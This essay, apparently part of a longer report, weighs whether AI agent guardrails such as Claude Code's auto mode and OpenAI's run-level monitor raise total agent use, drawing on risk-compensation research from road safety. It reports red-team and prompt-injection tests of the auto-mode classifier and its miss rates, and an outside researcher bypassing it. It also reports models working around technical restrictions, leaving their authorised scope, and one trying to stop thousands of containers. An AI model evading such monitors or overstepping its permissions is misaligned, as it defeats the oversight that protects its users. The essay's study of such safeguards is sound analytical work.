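Anthropic also paid two outside organisations to attack auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones to help Anthropic improve the classifier. The miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 percent across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic had never seen. On that unseen set, auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

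Trajectory Labs, the other organisation, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, without the guardrail, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent, so the test left auto mode very little to prevent. The scenarios were also only a sample of possible attacks. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that an outside researcher later got past auto mode in most of a handful of runs, using an attack that the commissioned test hadn't covered.

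*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favorable result for auto mode. The researchers tested its first version in April, without a commission from Anthropic. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81.0 percent of the resulting actions that it should have stopped. Even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, the classifier missed 70.3 percent of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

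Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17 percent, because they made their tasks ambiguous on purpose. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since. But people do give agents vague instructions, and the result suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how often they do so. The testers' prompts in the August study, by contrast, contained clearly dangerous commands.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested auto mode and five other existing systems on 682 coding tasks with hidden dangers. Between 14.8 and 21.2 percent of tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. The researchers' own system, which first runs each command in a sealed-off copy of the workspace and judges the observed effects, reduced this to 6.7 percent. However, they ran auto mode with another company's model as its classifier, so the test is weak evidence about the product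 Anthropic's customers use.

### Longer runs and more output

Anthropic presents auto mode as a way to get more autonomy. The August announcement recommends it for leaving models to run for hours on large tasks. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation. A user who accepts the default therefore gets both a guardrail and a more independent agent.

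*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that across all Claude Code usage, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. But removing prompts lengthens the time between interruptions even if the agent does the same work. For example, if a 90-minute job stops for approval every 45 minutes instead of every 5, the interval grows ninefold with no change in the number of actions. The figure shows that people review less often, but it doesn't measure growth in agent activity.

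Output is a better guide. Anthropic reports that at companies on the Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25 percent more pull requests, which are sets of code changes proposed for inclusion in a project. Anthropic doesn't specify in the announcement whether it compared these users with their own earlier work or with colleagues who don't use auto mode. If it compared them with colleagues, part of the difference may exist because keen users adopted auto mode first.

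Vorwerck's article shows that the change can differ between customers. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer described opening three or four sessions at once and leaving an agent to run from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Nuro had considered skipping permissions too dangerous to allow, so without auto mode it might not have run agents overnight at all. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, had wanted the speed of bypass mode without the risk, and for him auto mode adds a check. He still approves each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers for an article that promotes auto mode, so they illustrate possible baselines but not how common each one is.

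Autonomy was already rising before auto mode appeared, and the longest uninterrupted runs had nearly doubled in the preceding months. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* recounts that Anthropic spoke at the time of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Anthropic later found that the share of projects on GitHub, a large code-hosting site, with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Anyone who simply compared autonomy before and after auto mode would therefore attribute to it growth that was coming anyway.

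Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, around the time of the new default, but they surveyed each person only once and asked about coding agents in general, so the results can't show how much auto mode changed anyone's behaviour. When the researchers asked what would make developers grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A guardrail provides at least some of that, which hints that these developers expect to treat it as a complement to autonomy, though what people say they would do can differ from what they later do.

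### How much growth would cancel the benefit

The break-even growth in agent actions is the old miss rate divided by the new one. In the tester study, people missed 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116, which gives about 7.8. If users would otherwise have approved commands as carelessly as the testers did, agents could attempt almost eight times as many actions under auto mode without more dangerous ones getting through.

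The result changes with other baselines, even with auto mode's miss rate fixed at the study's 11 percent. The careful reviewer below is hypothetical, and the row for Yan's participants is only a rough comparison because they judged a different kind of action.

| What auto mode replaces | Miss rate before | Break-even growth |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass mode | 100% | 9.1 |
| Approval by the paid testers | 86.4% | 7.8 |
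| Approval by Yan's participants | 40% | 3.7 |
| Careful review | 5% | 0.5 |

The first two rows are close together because the testers' approval barely worked as a check. The result of this calculation therefore depends heavily on how many users still read the prompts and little on how many had already turned them off.

For the flagged sessions, dividing 6.3 by 2.4 gives a break-even growth factor of about 2.6. This factor applies to the number of sessions, not the number of actions. If auto-mode sessions are longer, the 2.4 percent already includes any harm from the extra length.

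If auto mode increased agent activity by the same 25 percent as pull requests, harm would fall to about 16 percent of its former level on the first estimate and about 48 percent on the second. But activity may have grown more than pull requests did, because an agent that experiments all night may take thousands of actions for three pull requests. On the first estimate, the benefit would disappear if actions per pull request rose by a factor of about 6.3. On the second, it would disappear if sessions per pull request rose by a factor of about 2.1.

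Neither break-even figure is reliable enough to show whether total harm fell. The figure of 7.8 comes from tests of obvious dangers in a staged environment. Suppose that in practice a tenth of harmful actions come from ambiguous requests like those Ji and colleagues studied, that auto mode misses 81 percent of these, and that people miss 86.4 percent of all harmful actions. Auto mode's overall miss rate would then be 18 percent, and break-even growth would be 4.8. Attentive users would lower break-even growth further.

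The 2.6 figure has a different weakness because it describes only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 30 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, because longer sessions offer more to flag, serious unrequested harm would occur in 0.63 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions. Auto mode would then be slightly worse. If the systems flagged 10 of every 10,000 sessions in both modes, the auto-mode rate would be 0.24, much better than the manual rate. The announcement gives the percentages but not the flagging rates or the number of sessions behind them.

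The users in that comparison had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anthropic was advising people to use it in isolated environments, so some of the gap may exist because users kept it away from valuable systems. Self-selection could also have narrowed the gap, if bold users adopted auto mode first and gave it riskier work. It is also unclear how well the grading model could judge what a user had meant to authorise, and misjudging that was the classifier's own most common error.

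Both calculations also assume that a missed action does as much damage as before. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to stop processes in about two thousand containers (isolated units of running software) and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode caught it, but one miss in a session like that could do more damage than many minor ones. Monthly counts of sessions and of serious incidents by severity, from before and after 14 August, would resolve much of this uncertainty, and Anthropic is best placed to publish them.

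## Guardrails as the condition for selling and releasing agents

Auto mode changed how people supervise an agent they were already using. Companies that sell guardrails go further and claim that many organisations won't run agents, or will run them only on minor tasks, until something can stop the agents from doing damage. If these companies are right, guardrails are a strong complement to agents, because much agent activity wouldn't exist without them.

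### The sellers' argument

The argument is that buyers hold back because an agent might do expensive damage. If a guardrail prevents most of that damage, they worry less, deploy more agents and give them more to do. Salesforce claims that guardrails let legal and compliance teams "say yes to AI deployment with confidence". hoop.dev's *Why Access Guardrails matter for AI accountability AI-assisted automation* advertises a product that checks commands before they reach a company's live systems, and promises automation that "scales with trust, not fear". *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) quotes the technology chief of Caylent, a cloud-services company, who expects the firms that first settle how to approve and limit agents to "move a lot faster" than the rest.

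All of these companies profit if customers believe the argument. It could still be true, but only for some projects. Suppose a company is considering three agents, and a guardrail costing $5,000 a year per agent would prevent 80 percent of the expected losses. All amounts are invented and in thousands of dollars a year.

| Agent's task | Benefit | Running cost | Expected loss | Net value without guardrail | Net value with guardrail |
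|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying refunds | 100 | 60 | 50 | −10 | 25 |
| Summarising meetings | 50 | 60 | 10 | −20 | −17 |
| Writing software tests | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 31 |

The guardrail changes the decision only for the refund agent. The meeting agent isn't worth its running cost even if it never does any harm, and the company would deploy the test-writing agent without a guardrail. How far guardrails enable agents therefore depends on how many planned agents resemble the refund agent. A survey about people's worries can't easily measure this, because the manager responsible for the test-writing agent may be worried too.

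### Cars and brakes

The familiar comparison with cars, which can go fast because they have brakes, makes the argument sound obvious. The economist Schumpeter used it for a different purpose in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He was defending patents, secrecy, long-term contracts, price policies and other ways in which businesses protect themselves from competition. Viewed at a single moment, these practices restrict output. But Schumpeter argued that investors need some protection when they commit money for years in a fast-changing market, so the restrictions often protect long-run expansion more than they impede it. He saw no more paradox in this than in saying that "motorcars are traveling faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes".

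The comparison shows that something that stops an activity can also increase it, so we can't conclude that guardrails lead to less autonomous AI just because they block many actions. But it doesn't show that guardrails lead to more, since other safety devices, such as speed limiters, do reduce an activity. Schumpeter accepted a similar limit to his own argument, granting that the net effect of business restrictions depends on the circumstances and that cartels throughout the economy might "sabotage all progress".

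The comparison to brakes is also about speed, so even if brakes make people drive faster, the number of crashes could go up or down. A driver who brakes too late is usually in the car, but when an agent fails, the lost data may belong to someone other than the company running it.

### Why firms say they hold back

Surveys of firms seem to support the sellers' main premise. In *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations by the consulting firm McKinsey, nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as the top barrier to fully scaling agents, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty and technical limitations. However, the respondents all had responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk management or AI investment, and risk managers may well rank risk higher than sales staff would.

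Surveys by software vendors rank the obstacles differently. Docker's *What's holding back AI agents?* puts security first, at 40 percent, but Docker sells software that isolates programs from one another. Confluent, which sells tools for handling live data, surveyed 4,625 IT leaders in 14 countries. Help Net Security's *Most agentic AI projects in production have stalled over data problems* reports that the most common obstacles in that survey were a lack of skills and organisational readiness (69 percent) and the unreliability of language models (68 percent). A guardrail can't supply the missing skills, and it helps only partly with unreliability, because it can block a payment to the wrong supplier but can't ensure that the agent pays the right one.

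Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 919 senior leaders at large enterprises and found that about half of agentic projects were still pilots or proofs of concept. Williams (2026), in *Security fears keep half of agentic AI stuck in pilots*, reports that security and governance concerns were limiting wider use. But new projects normally start as pilots, so not all of these projects were stuck.

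The most enthusiastic result comes from Caylent's survey of 200 senior leaders at companies in the US and Canada. Millares reports that 98 percent would let agents change live systems autonomously if the right safeguards were in place. Disagreeing would mean believing that no safeguards could ever be good enough, so the result doesn't show whether the leaders think today's guardrails are the right ones. In the same survey, 59.5 percent said their organisations already ran agents autonomously in production, so better safeguards could persuade only the remaining 40 percent or so to start.

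A well-known forecast from the business research company Gartner is also weaker evidence than it seems. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that organisations would cancel over 40 percent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It didn't estimate how many cancellations each factor would cause. The refund agent and the meeting agent in the invented example could both be among the cancelled projects, but a guardrail would save only the first. Gartner's analyst emphasised value more than risk, saying that most proposed uses of agents offered too little return because the models of the time couldn't pursue complex business goals by themselves. Models have improved a lot since then, so the balance of causes may have changed.

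### What firms do

Surveys also cover how firms use agents. This tests the premise better than asking firms what worries them, though it still relies on self-reports. *The state of AI in 2026*, another McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,719 responses in May and June 2026. An article contributed by a security vendor to The Hacker News (2026) cites an older survey by Team8. The results vary widely, mostly because the surveys count different things.

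| Survey | What it counts | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Team8, cited by The Hacker News | Any system in production that can answer and act | Nearly 70% |
| Docker | Agents in production, including early stages | 60% |
| Caylent, reported by Millares | Agents running autonomously in production | 59.5% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, large firms | Agents at scale in at least one business function | 40% |
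| Confluent, reported by Help Net Security | Agents on live data, doing work that once needed human review | 32% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, smaller firms | Agents at scale in at least one business function | 22% |

Even by the lower figures, many firms run agents despite their concerns. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year, while among smaller firms it stayed at 22 percent. Large firms can spend more on risk controls, which might explain the difference, but they can also spend more on engineers and computing power.

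Cost is a separate constraint. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, about one in five respondents said that operating costs limited their organisation's use of AI, and about one in ten said that costs limited its use of agents. The survey identified 92 "high performers", respondents who attribute a substantial part of their organisation's profit to AI. They were more likely than others to be scaling agents and to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. Guardrails that enable agents could explain this pattern, but so could firms with more agents having more unintended actions to prevent, and well-run firms may be better at both scaling agents and controlling them.

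The best evidence that guardrails are a condition for releasing agents comes from the limits firms put on agents they have already deployed. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which summarises its results, 68 percent of production agents ran for at most 10 steps before a person had to intervene, and 74 percent depended mainly on human evaluation. Developers restricted the agents' autonomy to keep their systems stable. In a KPMG survey covered by Cybersecurity Dive, 43 percent of respondents had identified high-risk uses in which they would not let agents act autonomously, and nearly 60 percent planned to have employees check each output.

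These results suggest that distrust has less effect on whether firms use agents than on how long the agents run, what they may access and how closely people review them. If so, better guardrails would increase total agency mostly by letting agents run longer, access more and work with less review, and the number of agents might change less. How much guardrails could achieve is uncertain, because the developers mainly complained about unreliability in general, which includes harmless failures. The survey is also from 2025, and coding agents, at least, now often run for much longer.

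*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable, because a person reviewed their output before it took effect. Guardrails could provide a similar check for agents that work unattended, and so help them spread too. But the paper doesn't test its explanation, and coding assistants might have spread quickly without review because they were so useful.

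Some firms deploy agents first and discover later that they need guardrails. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027, 40 percent of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps found only after an incident in production. If Gartner is right, fear didn't stop these firms from deploying agents. A guardrail that prevented such an incident would raise total agency by keeping existing agents in service, even if it led nobody to buy a new one. Salesforce observes that organisations deploy AI faster than they build the structures to govern it, which suggests that not all of them are waiting for guardrails.

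Insurance terms could provide firmer evidence than surveys, because an insurer that charges less for agents with a guardrail loses money if the guardrail doesn't work. If a policy covered an agent's mistakes only when a guardrail was running, and the firm wouldn't run the agent without insurance, the guardrail would be a condition of deployment.

### Guardian agents

Gartner (2025) calls AI systems that supervise agents "guardian agents" and describes three types. Reviewers check what an AI system produces, monitors track its actions for later follow-up, and protectors adjust or block actions while an agent is running. Protectors are guardrails, but a reviewer or monitor may detect harm without being able to stop it. Gartner's market figures cover all three types.

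Few firms seem to have bought guardian agents yet. According to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026), Gartner puts spending on them at less than 1 percent of companies' budgets for agentic AI and expects 5 to 7 percent by 2028. In its February 2026 market guide, quoted by The Hacker News, Gartner calls deployments "mainly prototypes or pilots". Many companies already had agents in production by then, so buying a separate guardian agent can't have been a general condition for deploying them. Many of these agents probably had other checks that may not appear in a budget for guardian agents, such as restricted permissions, human approval or a guardrail that came with the product, as auto mode does with Claude Code.

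In Gartner's account, companies adopt agents first, and then need automated oversight because the agents act faster than people can review. Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* adds that guardian agents make AI safer while reducing how much a person has to review. Growth in agents and growth in guardrails could therefore encourage each other, which would make it hard to tell from sales figures how much of the increase in agents is due to guardrails.

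A rising share of the budget doesn't show whether guardian agents replace other agents either. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on agentic AI, 1 percent of it on guardian agents, and that share then rises to 6 percent. If the total budget triples, spending on everything else grows from $9.9 million to $28.2 million. If the total stays the same, spending on everything else falls to $9.4 million. Gartner's forecast for 2028 is compatible with both outcomes. Gartner does expect guardian agents to replace older security software. IT Brew reports Gartner's prediction that by 2029 more than 70 percent of companies will no longer need about half of the existing systems that protect their agents' activities.

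### How OpenAI restored access to a paused model

OpenAI's decisions about one of its own models provide more direct evidence than surveys or forecasts. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a general-purpose model that it had designed to work autonomously for very long periods and released only for limited internal use. Where earlier models had stopped at a technical restriction, this one sometimes worked around it to finish its task. OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

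- It wrote new evaluations based on the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model further, partly to help it remember instructions over long runs.
- It added a run-level guardrail, a monitor that can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had taken unwanted actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

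OpenAI's pause and restart is the clearest case of a guardrail helping to return a stopped agent to use. The company stopped and resumed the same kind of use and gave its reasons for both decisions, whereas people in the surveys mostly say what worries them or what they would do under better conditions. OpenAI also acted on its concern by going without a valuable model during the pause. Because the model was not deployed during that time, everything it has done since is additional agent activity.

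Monitoring also contributed to the pause. OpenAI says it could identify the problems because it had kept the first deployment limited and monitored. If it had noticed less, it might have left the model running. Better oversight therefore reduced total agency at first and later helped increase it again.

OpenAI doesn't report how much the new monitor contributed, and its replays can't show this because the company made several changes at once.

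| | Without run-level monitor | With run-level monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Harm in 40 cases | Harm in 8 cases |
| Model after further training | Harm in 10 cases | Harm in 2 cases |

The monitor prevents harm in 32 cases if OpenAI adds it to the original model, but in only 8 if OpenAI has already trained the model further. If OpenAI were willing to restore access only at 5 harmful cases or fewer, it would need both changes, and it would make little sense to ask which change contributed more. Replaying the cases under all four conditions would at least show whether OpenAI could have restored access without the monitor.

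Even those replays would need a larger set of cases. OpenAI warns that the model may not try the same unwanted action each time, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstructed environments aren't perfect copies. If a replay causes no harm, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may have happened to do something else.

The monitor also leaves the final decision to the user, who can let the model continue if an alert looks like a false alarm. OpenAI's employees may decide more carefully than the participants in Yan's experiment did, especially with a model they know has caused problems. But frequent alerts could still lead to approval fatigue. OpenAI says it made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening protection.

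### Public releases

Safeguards can also affect who gets to use a model. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model at two safeguard levels, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. With one level, it would have had to choose between strict safeguards that interfere with some legitimate work and weaker ones that it might not want to offer to everyone. With two, it can reach more users without giving them all the same access.

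Unlike OpenAI's case, this comparison involves a single underlying model, so any difference in access must come from the safeguards and from how far Anthropic trusts the users. But these safeguards address misuse, not an agent's own errors. They can make Anthropic more willing to offer a powerful model to strangers, but they give much less reason to leave an agent unattended.

In late September 2026, however, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Guardrails on actions are supposed to catch this sort of failure, but OpenAI's existing safeguards were not enough to secure the release, even though the company had described its run-level monitor only two months earlier.

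One possible reason is scale. Suppose a model with a guardrail causes one serious incident in every 100,000 sessions. An internal trial of 1,000 sessions would have about a 1 percent chance of an incident, while a public release with 10 million sessions would lead to about 100 incidents. A guardrail that is good enough for limited internal use may therefore be far from adequate for public release. People outside the company are also likely to give the model tasks that its developers never tried.

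OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is nevertheless better evidence for the sellers' premise than any of the surveys. OpenAI held back a planned product, despite competitive pressure to release it, because it couldn't control the risk well enough. The decision is also evidence against the idea that any guardrail is enough. If OpenAI later releases the model because it has built a better guardrail, that guardrail could enable far more agent activity than the internal monitor did.

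## Risk compensation and moral hazard told apart

A company that runs more agents because it has a guardrail may be acting sensibly or recklessly, depending largely on who bears the loss when an agent fails. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity safer or makes it seem safer. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss.

"More risk" here means more than people would take if they had the safeguard but didn't change their behavior. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a review of research on drivers, explains this with a model by the economist Sam Peltzman. Drivers trade safety against speed and thrills, so when a car becomes safer, fast driving becomes less dangerous and they do more of it. If a new safety device cut a driver's yearly risk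 of death from 10 in 100,000 to 6, and the driver then sped up until it was 8, the driver would have compensated but would still be safer than before.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis, that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they are back at it. The driver would return to 10 in 100,000, and no safeguard would bring a lasting improvement unless it changed the target. Vrolix reports that critics fault Wilde for not explaining how people set the target or how to measure it.

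### Two firms that run more agents

Suppose a printing firm has agents order its paper, and a travel agency has agents rebook its customers' trips. At both firms, agents' mistakes cost $2 per task on average. Each firm gives its agents every task worth more to the firm than the loss it expects to bear, which comes to 1,000 tasks a month at each firm. The printing firm then installs a guardrail that halves the average loss. The travel agency installs no guardrail but rewrites its terms so that customers bear half of any loss.

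| | Printing firm | Travel agency |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per task | Falls from $2 to $1 | Stays at $2 |
| Part of it that the firm bears | Falls from $2 to $1 | Falls from $2 to $1 |
| Tasks per month | Rise from 1,000 to 1,400 | Rise from 1,000 to 1,400 |
| Total loss per month | Falls from $2,000 to $1,400 | Rises from $2,000 to $2,800 |

The printing firm is an example of risk compensation, and the travel agency of moral hazard. The two look the same in the firms' own accounts because each firm responds to the loss it expects to bear, which is the average loss per task multiplied by the firm's share of it. A guardrail lowers the average loss per task, which offsets at least some of the harm from any tasks the firm adds. Shifting losses to customers lowers only the firm's share, so every additional task adds to total harm.

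The 400 extra tasks are worth between $1 and $2 each to either firm. At the printing firm they cost $1 each in expected losses, so they are worth doing. At the travel agency they cost $2 each, and customers pay half of that, so all of them do more harm than good.

### Sensible growth and reduced vigilance

Risk compensation therefore isn't necessarily a mistake. The printing firm does more of something that has become safer, bears all the remaining losses, and still comes out ahead. Its decision would be mistaken if the guardrail seemed better than it was. If the firm believed that the average loss had fallen to 50 cents when it was really $1, it would also hand over tasks worth 70 cents and lose 30 cents on each. Vrolix describes a model by the psychologist Klebelsberg that makes the same point about roads, where accidents can increase if people's sense of safety improves more than actual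 safety does.

Reduced vigilance means that people stop watching because a safeguard seems to do it for them, even though they haven't chosen to take more risk. Some of the clearest evidence comes from adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. In a study that Vrolix cites, test drivers went no faster and followed no closer with the system than without it, but four of the 12 hit the car in front when the system failed. In another, 18 drivers on a closed track had to brake when the car ahead showed its brake lights, and they braked in time about a third less often with the system on. Both studies were small. In some other trials drivers did speed up, so one device can probably lead people both to watch less and to choose more risk.

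Approval fatigue is different because it comes from too many prompts, while vigilance can fail when there are hardly any. Suppose a reviewer misses 40 percent of harmful actions and a guardrail misses 10 percent. If their errors are independent and the reviewer stays attentive, only 4 percent get past both, and break-even growth compared with the reviewer alone is 10. If the reviewer stops looking because the guardrail is there, 10 percent get through and break-even growth drops to 4, even though nobody has decided to run more agents or give them harder work.

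### Car safety rules and the highway death rate

In the 1960s the US government required cars to have seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and several other safety features. Peltzman's 1975 study, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, estimated how deaths had depended on income, speed, alcohol, the share of young drivers and other factors before the rules. He used this to project how many people would have died without the rules, and the projection was about the same as actual deaths up to 1972. According to a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), the result he could put forward "most confidently" was that regulation had not affected the highway death rate.

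That is a full offset, meaning changes in behaviour cancelled the whole expected benefit. Peltzman also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents with only property damage had increased, as one would expect if protected drivers were less careful. But he inferred the carelessness from the gap between forecast and actual deaths. Any other factor that raised deaths in the late 1960s and was missing from his model would also produce such a gap.

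Full offset has not held up well. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) cited studies in which seat belts and safer car designs had substantially reduced occupants' deaths. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) used data up to 1981 and found some offset, but much less than the devices' direct benefit. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

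*Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, describes Peltzman's results as "proven to be erroneous". That seems too strong if it means that drivers don't compensate at all. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, still found an important offset, though they couldn't estimate it precisely. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests of car safety policies had found some offset, but those tests used national or state totals, which don't show how individual drivers behaved.

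### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws allow a better test, because a driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. If belts make drivers careless, more of these people should die. An early British study, summarised by Vrolix, found that after the 1983 law casualties fell 23 percent among car drivers, but deaths rose 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists. Its authors thought compensation was possible but did not rule out other causes.

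Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. Nearly all of them introduced seat-belt laws during that time, but in different years. Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and counted only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. For every 1 percent rise in belt use, deaths inside cars fell by 0.13 percent, while deaths outside cars changed by −0.04 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A simple comparison of states seemed to show risk compensation, with 0.16 percent more deaths outside cars for every 1 percent rise in belt use, but it is misleading because people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous.

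The study found no significant offset. Its margin of error for a 1 percent rise in belt use runs from a fall of about 0.28 percent in deaths outside cars to a rise of about 0.20 percent. But only about 5,000 people a year died outside cars, compared with 35,000 inside them. Even at the top of that range, there would be about 10 more deaths outside cars and 47 fewer inside, an offset of about a fifth.

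In one version of the analysis, however, deaths outside cars rose by 8 or 9 percent under laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. Cohen and Einav couldn't explain the increase, but they doubt that it was compensation, since it disappeared in another version and belt use itself had no such effect. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* later replicated their estimates and added 22 years of data. It found that these stricter laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a database of replications.

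Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. They attribute the difference to how the government had measured belt use, rather than to risk compensation. Likewise, if a guardrail prevents less harm than its seller promised, the seller's forecast may have been too high, and users may not have changed their behaviour at all.

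### The Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. They are a closer parallel to AI guardrails than seat belts are, because they help prevent accidents instead of making them less severe. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, so reckless drivers could not choose the cars that had them. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

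According to Vrolix, the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more near-collisions. Their accident rate was slightly higher than other drivers', but the difference was not statistically significant. Riskier driving therefore offset about all of the reduction in accidents that the brakes would otherwise have brought.

The compensation may have been only partial when measured by harm. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, notes that the crashes the brakes apparently caused were less severe than those they prevented, which suggests that total harm fell. However, Vrolix describes another year of accident data from the same taxi company, in which severity did not differ. Aschenbrenner and Biehl also list inattention among the ways drivers used up the benefit, so their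 result combines risk compensation with reduced vigilance.

Other studies of how people drive with these brakes have had conflicting results. In Oslo, taxis with anti-lock brakes stayed an average of 2.2 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. But NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lent people instrumented cars for a month with anti-lock brakes and a month without, and found no significant effect on speed, following distance or lane changes.

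The Federal Register's *Technical Report on the Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars* (2009) summarises a US government study in which anti-lock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell by 13 percent, but fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9 percent. Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009) adds that non-fatal crashes fell by 6 percent for cars and 8 percent for light trucks. A driver whose wheels don't lock can swerve to avoid an obstacle and may end up off the road, so the extra run-off-road crashes need not come from bolder driving.

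### When people are likely to compensate

In a lecture, the road safety researcher Hedlund described risk compensation as "using up" added safety through riskier actions. As Vrolix summarises his argument, people are likely to do this if they notice the safeguard, are affected by it, have a motive to change their behaviour and are free to change it. The table applies these conditions to people and organisations that use a guarded agent.

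| Condition | Developer | Business customer | Individual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the guardrail | Yes, because it builds and tests it | Usually, because the seller advertises it | Yes if prompts disappear, perhaps not if it works silently |
| Feels its effect | Fewer incidents and a stronger case for release | Less staff time spent on review | Fewer interruptions and less worry |
| Has a motive to change | More revenue from wider use | Strong if agents save a lot of labour | Strong if the user gains from extra output |
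| Is free to change | Mostly, within the law and its own safety rules | Less so if regulators or contracts set limits | Yes on a personal account, less so if an employer fixes the settings |

A freelance programmer who uses a coding agent meets all four conditions. So does a developer, although competitors may also influence what it does. Business customers are harder to predict, because different people within one company may meet different conditions. An engineer may notice that the agent makes fewer mistakes, a department head may gain from using it more, and a compliance officer may be the only one who can widen its permissions.

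Protection may make people take more risks even if they don't notice it. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, had some participants wear a bicycle helmet and others a baseball cap, supposedly just to hold an eye tracker. The helmet wearers took more risks in a laboratory task where a helmet could not protect them. Office work is very different from a laboratory task, but if the effect carries over to agents, a guardrail against harmful deletions might make someone bolder about letting an agent send emails.

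*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, the study of Oslo taxis, supports the idea that people compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for those that reduce injuries. By that logic, a guardrail would lead people to take more risks than a good backup would. But Vrolix also cites US studies in which people seemed to drive more aggressively in cars with airbags, so the pattern isn't reliable.

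A person's earlier experience may also matter. In a go-kart experiment, drivers who started without a seat belt sped up when they put one on. Someone who spent a year answering Claude Code's permission prompts may likewise react more strongly to auto mode than someone who has only used auto mode.

### Telling the three apart in people who use agents

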